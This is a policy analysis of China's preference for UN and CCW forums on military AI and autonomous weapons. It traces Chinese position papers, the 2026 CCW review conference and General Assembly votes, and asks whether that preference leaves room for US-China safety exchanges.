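# China's Preference for United Nations Forums on Military AI, and Whether It Leaves Room for Safety Exchange with the United States

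## The forums where military AI is discussed, and what a state gains by choosing one

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI by armed forces for any purpose, from moving supplies to choosing targets. No treaty covers it as a whole. Governments discuss it in several forums and disagree about which should produce rules. China says the work belongs in the United Nations and in treaty bodies linked to it, and it has not joined the main declaration on the subject, which the United States launched in 2023. The two countries are the leading AI powers, and a military AI system that failed or misinterpreted the other side's actions during a confrontation between them could do great harm. The differences between the forums partly determine whether China's preference for the UN leaves room for the two governments to work on that danger directly.

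### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Much of what armed forces do with AI involves no weapon. In June 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published a summary of the uses governments had described to him, including intelligence and surveillance, support for commanders' decisions, cyber defence, logistics and training. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) discuss this wide range of uses alongside the older, narrower debate about autonomous weapons.

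Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States dispute the details of this definition, which determines how many existing weapons a future rule would cover. India, Japan and Singapore want it to cover only weapons that also identify their targets, partly to exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and others reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it.

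Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons separately from the rest of military AI mostly for reasons of history and legal form. They took up autonomous weapons first, more than a decade ago, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The discussion there centers on international humanitarian law, the law on how wars may be fought, and excludes AI that is not a weapon, such as a program that plans supply routes. Governments have paid much attention to the wider field only since 2023, and their views on it are less developed. Bruun and colleagues count 73 states that sent Guterres their views on lethal autonomous weapons in 2024, and 31 that sent views on the rest of military AI a year later.

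An important consequence for China and the United States is that even a complete agreement on LAWS would not cover software that ranks targets for an officer to approve. Such software is military AI but, on the usual definition, not an autonomous weapon. Yet many of the submissions to Guterres singled out AI that supports decisions on the use of force as especially risky.

### Four kinds of forum

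| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty body (the CCW) | 128 states parties, among them China, Russia and the United States | By consensus: one objection stops a decision | A protocol binds the states that ratify it; anything less is political |
| UN General Assembly | All UN members, with one vote each | By majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Nobody in law: resolutions are recommendations |
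| Voluntary coalition | States that endorse a text | The leader drafts; others endorse or stay out | Endorsers, politically and not legally |
| Direct talks | Two governments | Both must agree | The two governments, as tightly as they choose |

Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the CCW's work on autonomous weapons, under the same consensus rule as the treaty's other meetings. Under this rule, a text can pass if no state formally objects, even if some disagree with it. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, describe how a state can let a text pass and put its reservations on the record. China and ten other states, including Russia and Iran, did so in July 2023 in a UN working group on information and communications technologies, where they reserved the right to "interpret or reject" provisions that contradicted their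 national principles and laws. A state can also keep quiet while another objects, so the record of who blocked a text can understate how many governments disliked it.

The veto rests on habit more than on law. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces it to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that this failure to agree set no rule for later meetings, but the habit has lasted.

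Its effect on wording was plain at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the text through the last night. "Protocol" became "instrument", a reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared, and by half past three in the morning "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", reportedly because Russia would not accept "negotiate". Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the conference president, Julien Thoni, gave a compatible account of the last change in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He said that some countries, which he did not name, objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

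A state's power to block a treaty in a consensus forum is limited, because the majority can move the negotiations to another forum. Governments that could not get bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) negotiated them elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a consensus conference, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. A blocking state is not bound by such a treaty unless it joins, but it loses its say over the text.

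No member has a veto in the General Assembly. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, acts on drafts before the full Assembly does, and at the 2025 session it voted on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted. Under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, an abstention counts as not voting, so a state can withhold its support without making adoption any harder. The Assembly is attractive for its reach, since every member has a mission in New York, while some have none in Geneva, where the CCW meets. A resolution is only a recommendation, and Ebo and Prizeman add that later negotiators are less likely to reuse wording adopted by vote than wording adopted by consensus. A large country's refusal to join a consensus therefore makes the wording less likely to be reused, even if that country loses the vote.

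"The UN" thus covers two quite different machines, one in which China can stop a decision and one in which it can be outvoted. (The Security Council, where China has a formal veto, has held debates on AI but has set no rules for military AI.)

A voluntary coalition consists of the states that choose to endorse its text. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, the American text that China did not join, leaves any later changes to "the endorsing States". The drafter gains speed and control of the wording, but the text reaches fewer states. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in 2023, also produce texts for states to endorse. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about sixty countries endorsed each of the first two, but only 35 endorsed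 the third, in February 2026. Neither China nor the United States endorsed the third, so absence from a coalition text does not by itself show a preference for the UN. Guterres's report also records an objection of principle, that initiatives outside the UN may split the field and undercut more inclusive efforts.

Direct talks are the simplest arrangement. Two governments choose the subject, the level of the officials and the degree of secrecy, and nothing happens unless both agree. They can discuss things that neither would raise with 126 other governments present, but they cannot make rules for anyone else.

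### One rule on testing in four forums

One possible rule would require a state to test any weapon that uses AI in realistic conditions before fielding it, and again after any significant change. Versions of this rule are already in circulation. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, includes testing and evaluation among its measures. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the testing requirements in the group's later draft essential to meaningful human control. The American declaration also has a testing measure, which covers all military AI.

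China could block the rule in the CCW by objecting. More quietly, it could ask for "should" in place of "must", or for a national security exception. (The *Rolling Text* already has such a qualification in a sentence encouraging states to exchange practices on legal reviews of new weapons.) It could also let the rule pass and record its own interpretation, or decline to ratify a protocol that contained it. Any rule that survived would apply only to LAWS, so the target-ranking software would go untested.

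In the General Assembly, China could propose an amendment, which members would have to vote on before the draft itself. It could ask for a separate vote on the testing paragraph, then vote against that paragraph and for the rest. Or it could abstain and explain why. If most members wanted the rule, they would adopt it anyway, but China's armed forces would not be legally required to test anything.

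When a rule appears in a coalition text, China can only decide whether to endorse it. If it stays out, it can neither block nor amend the rule. If it endorses, it publicly promises to apply a standard that another government wrote, and under the American declaration it would also have to "release appropriate information" about how it does so.

In bilateral talks, China and the United States could each refuse to discuss the subject, rewrite every word, or make agreement conditional on something unrelated. But these talks are the only forum where a rule could easily become specific. The two delegations could compare how each tests a drone that has lost its radio link, a level of detail that 128 governments are unlikely to reach in public.

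China has a veto both in the CCW and in direct talks with the United States, so if it wanted only control over the outcome, it would have little reason to avoid a bilateral channel. But direct talks cannot offer a wide audience or the standing that comes from helping to write rules for all states. A government that cared mainly about audience and standing would value a private exchange with Washington less, and might think it weakened the claim that military AI is a matter for all states.

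### Four steps of safety exchange

A bilateral safety exchange is any direct exchange between the United States and China meant to lower the risk of accidents, misjudgement or loss of control in military AI. Such exchanges range from a sentence in a summit statement to the inspection of a laboratory, so it helps to group them by what each requires the two governments to give up.

1. Shared statements of principle. The two governments declare that they hold the same view, and each acts on it alone. Neither discloses anything. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
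2. Notification and crisis channels. Each side tells the other about certain events, such as a test or a malfunction, and someone answers when the other calls. The cost is candour at a bad moment: a government may have to admit that its own system has failed.
3. Exchange of testing and assurance methods. Specialists show each other how they look for failures and what evidence they require before they trust a system. This gives away knowledge.
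4. Verification. Each side lets the other check that it is doing what it promised. This gives access, to equipment or records or sites, and the other side may learn more from it than the agreement intended.

The distinction between acting in parallel and acting jointly comes from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls these coordination and collaboration, and explains why the third step is so much riskier than the first. Some safety techniques also improve a system's performance, so a state that shares them may strengthen its rival. Joint work can expose sensitive information and give a hostile partner the chance to plant a hidden flaw in what the two build.

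Rivals have cooperated at this level before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think this was possible because both sides saw the benefit and because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Methods for testing a modern targeting system are probably not simple enough to explain this safely. The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent for the fourth step. Under it, states fly unarmed aircraft with standardised sensors over one another's territory, and the observed country may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Software is harder to check in this way because its owner can change it after the inspection.

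The order of the steps is rough, and governments need not follow it; they could open a crisis line without ever agreeing on principles. Bucknall and colleagues judge research into verification mechanisms to be one of the safer subjects for rivals to share. That does not move step four lower, because a case reaches step four only when governments submit to inspection, not when they develop a method of inspection together. A case belongs on the highest step that the two governments have actually carried out, so a promise to set up a channel counts as a statement until somebody can use the channel.

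### Exclusion or channelling

China's preference for the UN has two possible readings. On the exclusion reading, it rules out a bilateral safety exchange, because China holds that questions about military AI belong to all states and so will not settle them with just one. On the channelling reading, China will deal with the United States directly, but its preference affects what the two discuss and what they do with the result.

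Refusals would support the exclusion reading if China gave the forum as its reason. The evidence would be stronger if China accepted a measure in Geneva or New York and then declined the same measure when Washington offered it privately. A Chinese refusal over Taiwan or export controls would support neither reading, because the choice of forum would not be the cause.

The channelling reading needs more support than proof that talks took place, because almost any meeting has some form, and one could always say later that the preference had shaped it. The reading has to predict that China keeps bilateral talks to risks between the two countries and leaves general rules to the UN, that joint texts borrow UN language or defer to UN processes, or that China takes bilateral results to the UN afterwards. If China's dealings with Washington showed none of these signs, the preference would have no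 effect on them, and both readings would be wrong.

A short record of exchange is weak evidence about whether China's preference for UN forums leaves room for safety exchange with the United States. The higher steps are difficult for any pair of rivals, whatever they think of the UN, and the United States can refuse too. The stronger evidence in each case is which government declined, at which step, and on what grounds.

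## Autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University, observes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China has set out its views on autonomous weapons mainly before the CCW's expert group. China's papers and statements to CCW meetings span about ten years. They record what China accepts in the forum it prefers, which is needed to tell whether a later Chinese refusal in talks with Washington is about the forum or the measure itself.

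### Chinese papers from 2016 to 2025

China was early among large military powers in asking for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. In a paper for the CCW's review conference in December 2016, it supported a binding protocol on their use, modeled on the convention's 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons. In April 2018, its delegation told the expert group that it wanted a short protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development.

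How much such a ban would restrict depends on the definition, which China supplied in a position paper the same month. It wrote that LAWS should be understood as fully autonomous lethal weapons with at least five features:

- Lethality: the weapon carries a payload sufficient to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes in the task or controls it at any point, from start to finish.
- Impossibility of termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
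- Indiscriminate effect: the weapon kills and maims whatever the conditions, the scenario or the target.
- Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions and capabilities beyond what humans expected.

China also said that, until states had fully discussed the technology, they should not adopt premises or conclusions that might hold back the development of AI.

In December 2021 China widened the discussion to all military uses of AI, when Li Song, its disarmament ambassador, brought a position paper to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference. The South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* quotes Li's objection to using AI "to seek absolute military superiority" and to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. China asked all states, especially the major powers, to develop military AI prudently, and it listed strategic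 miscalculation among the dangers. It proposed national self-restraint, human control over weapons throughout their life cycle, and rules that all states would help to write. Much of this lay outside the CCW's scope. Miscalculation between major powers is also the danger that a bilateral exchange would address, and China raised it in a multilateral forum years before the Chinese and US governments discussed it in any detail.

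In a July 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems. Unacceptable systems, which states should prohibit, have the five features China listed in 2018, in nearly the same words. (Mako dates the list to 2022, but China was reusing it.) China had used these features to define all LAWS, but now used them to define only those that should be banned. Acceptable systems may be highly autonomous, provided that they always remain under human control. By this China meant that people can suspend the weapon at any time and that its use complies with the basic principles of international humanitarian law: distinction between civilians and combatants, proportionality between civilian harm and military gain, and precaution in attack.

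In November 2022 China submitted another position paper to the CCW's annual meeting, this one on the ethics of AI. Most of it concerned civilian technology. China urged governments to put ethics first when they regulate AI, called for an international agreement on the subject with wide participation, and objected to exclusive groups of countries that obstruct other countries' technological development. None of this could have become a CCW protocol, and China was using the meeting to publish a general position on AI.

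China submitted its most recent paper (China, 2025) for the CCW's annual meeting of 12–14 November 2025, although it is dated 27 November. The paper is less detailed on military AI, which only one of its nine paragraphs covers. Much of the rest describes Chinese help with clearing mines. China also made a few proposals that it tied to Xi Jinping's Global Governance Initiative, his plan for international institutions. It called the CCW "the most appropriate forum for discussions on LAWS" and asked for substantive progress as soon as possible. It cited its papers of 2021 and November 2022 but did not restate its definition, which Mako finds unchanged in China's contributions through the 2025 sessions.

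China also did not mention a binding instrument in that paper. A month earlier in New York, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs had supported negotiating one "when the conditions are mature". Mako quotes almost the same phrase from a 2024 Chinese statement and explains that states must first agree on a working description of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. China had asked for a protocol in 2016 and 2018, but by 2024 it supported one only after an agreement that any party, including China, could block.

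### A loitering munition under the Chinese definition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area, finds a target and dives into it. Suppose an army launches one to search a valley for armoured vehicles. The munition compares its camera images with a stored library of shapes and attacks a match without human approval. Its operator monitors it by radio and can call it back until the last seconds of the dive.

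This is an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. The table shows how it and a second version, which the army sends out with no radio link, compare with China's five features.

| Feature | With a recall link | Without any link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Present | Present |
| Autonomy throughout the task | Doubtful, since the operator can intervene | Present |
| Impossibility of termination | Absent | Present |
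| Indiscriminate effect | Absent: it seeks armoured vehicles | Absent, for the same reason |
| Evolution | Absent: its software is fixed | Absent |

If a weapon must have all five features at once to be prohibited, the recall link alone keeps the first version outside the prohibition. The second version has no recall link, so nobody can stop it after launch. China's definition would still not prohibit an army from fielding thousands of these weapons, because they search for a particular kind of target and do not learn.

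The munition would fall within the ban only if its designers removed the target library, so that it attacked anything it met, and added software that changed its own behaviour in ways they could not foresee. Few commanders would want such a weapon, because it would endanger their own troops. It would also already be unlawful, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party, prohibits attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and a weapon that kills regardless of target cannot be directed at one. The new prohibition would therefore add very little to the law.

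The rest of the Chinese scheme is stricter, but it leaves a gap between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. The munition without a link fails China's test for an acceptable system because people cannot suspend it at any time, yet it has only three of the five features that define an unacceptable one. The gap also includes many of the weapons that worry other governments most, which choose their own targets with reasonable care but which nobody can call back. China could close the gap by treating every weapon that fails the test for acceptable systems as prohibited, which would turn one of the narrowest proposals in the CCW into a fairly demanding one.

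### Criticism of the definition, and China's answer

Mako concludes in the Lieber Institute article that the five-part test suits a government that is developing many of the systems the test excludes. Using those systems could still break the law. A weapon with high but not full autonomy might fail to distinguish a civilian from a combatant in a crowded place, where its behaviour is hard to predict. Mako thinks "appropriate" human involvement, the phrase China applies to permitted systems, describes supervising a weapon better than approving each attack, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for an unlawful strike. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the weapons comply with the law, because China discloses very little about how it reviews the legality of new weapons. Mako grants that other major powers also disclose little.

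In 2023 fourteen other governments, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a different test in a draft CCW protocol. It would prohibit any autonomous weapon unable to comply with international humanitarian law and require strict human oversight of the others. Under that rule, the munition's legality would depend on how well it works. If its camera confused farm machinery with tanks in the valley where the army meant to use it, the weapon would be illegal, with or without a recall link. This test is difficult to apply because only the weapon's owner knows the error rate.

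Mako reports no Chinese reply to these criticisms. Chinese delegations defend their approach in general terms, as a balance between humanitarian principles and legitimate security needs, and this defence has some merit. Many warships carry guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because no human could react in time. A broad ban on weapons that select and engage targets would include these guns unless the drafters wrote an exception. China can also point out that it demands human control over systems in its acceptable category. But those demands have less weight than the prohibition, because China has not said how anyone would establish that a weapon "always" remains under control. Without an agreed method, the country that owns the weapon would decide whether it qualifies.

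The definition makes it easy for China to support a treaty, because a ban on weapons with all five features would not deprive its armed forces of anything they are likely to want. A Chinese diplomat could accept that ban in Geneva and refuse an American proposal about recallable munitions the next day without changing position. The refusal would be based on the proposal's substance rather than the forum.

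### The expert group's report of September 2026

In 2023, the CCW's members gave the GGE a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Elements are the components of an agreement. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open whether the agreement would be a treaty, a political declaration or something in between. States that oppose a treaty would probably not have agreed to start work without that wording.

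The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, organised the work around the rolling text, a draft that the chair revises after each round of comments from delegations. No state is committed to any sentence of such a text until all states accept the whole. In den Bosch proposed the text during the group's second session of 2024 and kept revising it until the last session in 2026. The group met formally for ten days in each of the mandate's three years, and In den Bosch also held many informal consultations.

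One dispute over the text was about the word "lethal". Some governments and humanitarian organisations prefer the term "autonomous weapons systems" without it, because the law of war also protects people from injury and their homes from destruction. Keeping the word makes it easier to argue that the rules do not cover, for instance, a drone that hunts for radar antennas and may kill nobody. China's definition has begun with lethality since 2018, so China could hardly accept a text without the word unless it abandoned that definition. The group's mandate also contained the word, which helped the states that wanted to keep it.

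By September 2025 many governments thought the text was good enough to negotiate from. Brazil told the group so on behalf of 42 countries, and a year later Automated Decision Research, which monitors state positions for the campaign Stop Killer Robots, put the number above 70. But the mandate required consensus, and the last session, which opened on 31 August 2026, was short. According to an automatic transcript of the opening, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, In den Bosch, told delegates that they had the room for only thirty more hours. He asked them to skip general speeches because they already knew each other's positions, and announced further consultations in the evenings. Later in the session he circulated a revised draft of the report and suggested a first reading of it, according to a second United Nations transcript (2026).

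The group adopted the report by consensus on Friday 4 September. In den Bosch described its contents to the review conference's preparatory committee the following week, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States had agreed on a characterisation of LAWS and on the application of international humanitarian law, with related prohibitions and regulations. They accepted that humans must exercise enough judgement and control to ensure that users comply with the law. They also accepted measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on the principle that people must be able to understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect.

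The group made major concessions to reach consensus. Austria told the committee that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Løvold calls the report heavily watered down and names the United States and Russia as the states that weakened it. The group also recommended that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a state could accept them in September and argue against them later.

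China accepted the report along with everyone else and, unlike Austria, did not complain about it to the committee. Its consent shows only that it found the text acceptable. Still, the report contains commitments that go well beyond a ban on weapons with all five Chinese features. Its measures on risk apply to the development and use of weapons that would remain legal, such as the recallable munition, and resemble what American and Chinese specialists might discuss in an exchange on testing. If China ever rejected similar measures in talks with Washington, that refusal could fairly be compared with its acceptance of these. The refusal would mean less if China objected to the added detail possible in bilateral talks, because the elements agreed in Geneva are general.

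### China's request for a "mutually acceptable mandate"

At the preparatory committee, where each government could say what should happen next, China made a short statement on autonomous weapons. China welcomed the report, praised the chair, and supported the continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the convention. It also said it expected the review conference to reach "through consensus-based negotiations a mutually acceptable mandate" for further work.

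A quick reader could take this for a call to negotiate a treaty. The negotiations in that sentence, however, are those that would produce the mandate. China did not say whether the mandate itself should be to negotiate a protocol, to go on discussing elements, or something else. (The wording comes from machine transcription, so small details may be off, but the sense is clear enough.)

Other speakers in the same session were more definite. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that another round of deliberation would settle nothing. Russia wanted a new mandate under which the group would "remain a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing reason for new prohibitions or restrictions, and it thought each state should decide for itself how to keep its weapons under human control. Unlike Russia, China supports developing rules, but it also asked for a mandate acceptable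 to all. A mandate to negotiate could not meet that condition while Russia opposed it, so China could expect a weak result without asking for one.

China had said that negotiations should wait until states agreed on a working characterisation and on scope. The expert group had just agreed on a characterisation by consensus, and the chair presented it as a common understanding meant to last for years. A government eager for a treaty might have declared the condition met, or at least half met, but China did not do so in this statement. It may have considered the scope still unsettled. That view would have had some basis, since the elements were provisional and Austria's complaint shows how much disagreement the final text hid.

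Other governments share China's view that the CCW is the proper place for this work. Russia told the committee that the convention was the best possible platform and that moving the subject to another forum would be counterproductive. The United Kingdom called the convention uniquely suited to the task. The United States has for years described the CCW as the right forum for LAWS, including when it explained its votes on General Assembly resolutions. Governments with very different aims can agree on this because the consensus rule lets each of them block a text it dislikes.

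The United States also prefers the CCW for autonomous weapons, but it has launched its own political declaration and discussed military AI with Beijing directly. Support for the CCW is therefore compatible with work elsewhere. In the 2025 paper, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum "for discussions on LAWS", which does not reserve intelligence software, nuclear command systems or crisis communication for the CCW.

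China has also supported the forum with money. In the 2025 paper, China reports annual donations to the CCW's support unit, which help developing countries attend. At the expert group's last session, it was one of six governments that paid for ten visiting delegates. The sums are small, but they suggest that China wants the forum to continue and to gain members.

### The Seventh Review Conference, November 2026

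Two proposals for a negotiating mandate preceded the conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama first proposed that an expert group negotiate for twenty-five days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol the same year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable of fifteen days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Schialer and Thoni, the conference president, then held private consultations with the missions in Geneva.

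Both proposals had a difficult start because of a dispute over observers. Russia had long objected to how observers, including the European Union and non-governmental organisations, took part in CCW meetings. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the transcript of the preparatory committee's first day, records that in September Russia let the committee confirm its rules of procedure only on the understanding that such observers would make no accusations against states. On the eve of the conference, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to raise the matter again. Russia did, and the dispute disrupted the opening day, 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold writes that Russia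 blocked the agenda.

Support for a treaty was still broad. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Such counts are a poor guide to China's position, because its support is conditional and could be counted either way.

The replacement of "negotiate" by "elaborate" on the last night was the end of a longer retreat. Løvold followed the wording as it changed in the closed meeting:

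| Time | What the draft would have states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" and "instrument or instruments" as alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
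| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus |

By Thursday, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark text that at least one delegation has not accepted. The majority then gave up one feature after another in the hope of winning Russian and American support, and by two in the morning they had removed the promise of a treaty from the draft. Russia still objected, reportedly to the word "negotiate" as well as to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates in the corridors said that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow permitting negotiations of any kind.

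The removal of "negotiate" drew the most attention, but it may have been the smaller concession. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime. The committee produced one, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. A mandate to elaborate can therefore lead to a treaty if it specifies one. The Geneva text specifies only an instrument, and it no longer requires the drafters to include any prohibition.

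States have until 2028 to decide whether the instrument will be binding, what it will prohibit, and whether it will do more than restate existing law. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) summarises the result as two years to suggest rules that could be legally binding or optional. The group will again work by consensus, so a single party could still block a binding text. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of the seven sponsors of the faster timetable, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

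The evidence that Russia weakened the text is stronger than the evidence that the United States did. Løvold attributes specific objections to Russia and gives the hour when the wording changed. The account of the American role is more general, describing pressure on the draft during the week and satisfaction with the result. The Associated Press reports that advocacy groups blamed obstruction, largely by Russia, though activists also accused the United States. Many of these witnesses campaign for a treaty, and the decisive bargaining took place in private.

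Neither Løvold nor the Associated Press mentions China in describing the week, so their accounts do not show whether it backed the majority's proposal, supported Russia's changes, or said nothing while others objected. China did not block the final decision, which passed by consensus. The decision also fits China's request in September that the work continue inside the CCW and proceed only by consensus. But this does not prove that China worked for the outcome, because Russia's open resistance would have been enough to produce it alone.

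## Votes on military AI in the UN General Assembly

China seldom has to reveal how strongly it objects to a text in the CCW, because another government often objects first. But when the General Assembly holds a recorded vote, each government has to choose publicly. Since 2023 the Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons, military AI in general, and AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems a state uses to detect attacks, decide on nuclear use and transmit the order.

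### Six resolutions, 2023 to 2025

In this table, "did not oppose" means only that the country was not among those that voted no.

| Subject | Resolution | For, against, abstaining | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 78/241, 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Abstained | In favour |
| Autonomous weapons | 79/62, 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Did not oppose | Did not oppose |
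| Autonomous weapons | 80/57, 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Abstained | Against |
| Military AI in general | 79/239, 24 December 2024 | 159–2–5 | In favour | In favour |
| Military AI in general | 80/58, 1 December 2025 | 167–5–5 | In favour | Against |
| Nuclear command | 80/23, 1 December 2025 | 118–9–44 | Did not oppose | Against |

The December 2025 totals come from a United Nations press release, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which lists China among the seven abstentions on autonomous weapons. For the nuclear resolution, it names only the nine opponents. Six of them have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, are not among the opponents.

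In 2023, 152 states supported the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a discussion forum post. Support for such resolutions rose to 166 states in 2024, which Human Rights Watch (2024) called a record, and has changed little since. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* appears to report the committee vote of autumn 2026.

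The main change was in how the United States voted. It supported the general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It also supported the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons but opposed the 2025 one. China voted the same way on each subject at the beginning and end of the period.

In December 2025 the United States and Russia voted against all three resolutions, while China voted against none. China was willing to vote no on other texts. On the same day it was one of five states to oppose a resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, which 147 states supported. It could have voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons too, but chose a milder response.

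The resolutions on autonomous weapons have moved gradually toward negotiations. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 it set up consultations in New York, open to all members, alongside the work of the CCW. In 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

The Assembly has adopted resolutions on military AI in general, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, in which it has asked governments only for their views, first in writing and then at a meeting. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors proposed to go step by step and did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

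### Why China abstains on autonomous weapons

In October 2025 the Chinese delegation welcomed the expert group's progress but repeated that negotiating a treaty would first require agreement on a description of the weapons and on the scope of the rules (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). The delegation did not mention the resolution, but these conditions explain an abstention well. China considered a push towards negotiations premature and would have endorsed one by voting yes, but voting no would have meant opposing more than 160 governments over a treaty it says it wants.

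Other explanations for China's vote are possible, but a comparison with the resolution on military AI in general weakens several of them. One is that China objected to the human rights language. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (resolution 80/57, 2025) affirms that international human rights law applies to these weapons. But China supported the resolution on military AI, which contains similar language that India and the United States both objected to.

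Another possible explanation is that China is suspicious of texts with Western sponsors. Russia told the committee that the resolution on military AI promoted an exclusively Western approach, based on an idea of "responsible use" that does not appear in humanitarian law. It also objected to the prominence given to the REAIM summits, which take place outside the UN. Iran voted against every paragraph containing the word "responsible". Mexico supported the resolution but abstained on some paragraphs, partly because states had never agreed on what the word meant. China may have shared some of these doubts, but it still voted for the resolution as a whole.

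Belarus abstained on the same resolution because it wanted existing bodies, such as the CCW's expert group and the UN Disarmament Commission, to deal with military AI. China could easily have made the same argument, but it does so only about autonomous weapons. China's support for the broader resolution is good evidence that it does not regard the CCW as the proper forum for all military AI.

A government that objects to part of a draft resolution can abstain on that paragraph and still vote for the whole. India voted for the resolution on military AI but abstained on the two paragraphs about human rights law. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists eleven separate votes on paragraphs of the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. The most contested paragraph passed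 in the Assembly by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions. Nineteen governments withheld support from that paragraph, compared with 13 from the whole resolution, so some probably disliked the paragraph but still voted for the resolution.

China abstained on the resolution itself, so its objection probably went beyond a single sentence. It more likely objected to the Assembly steering the CCW by setting a direction for its experts and holding its own consultations in New York. China does not seem to mind the Assembly praising the CCW, since a separate resolution supporting the convention passed without a vote the same year.

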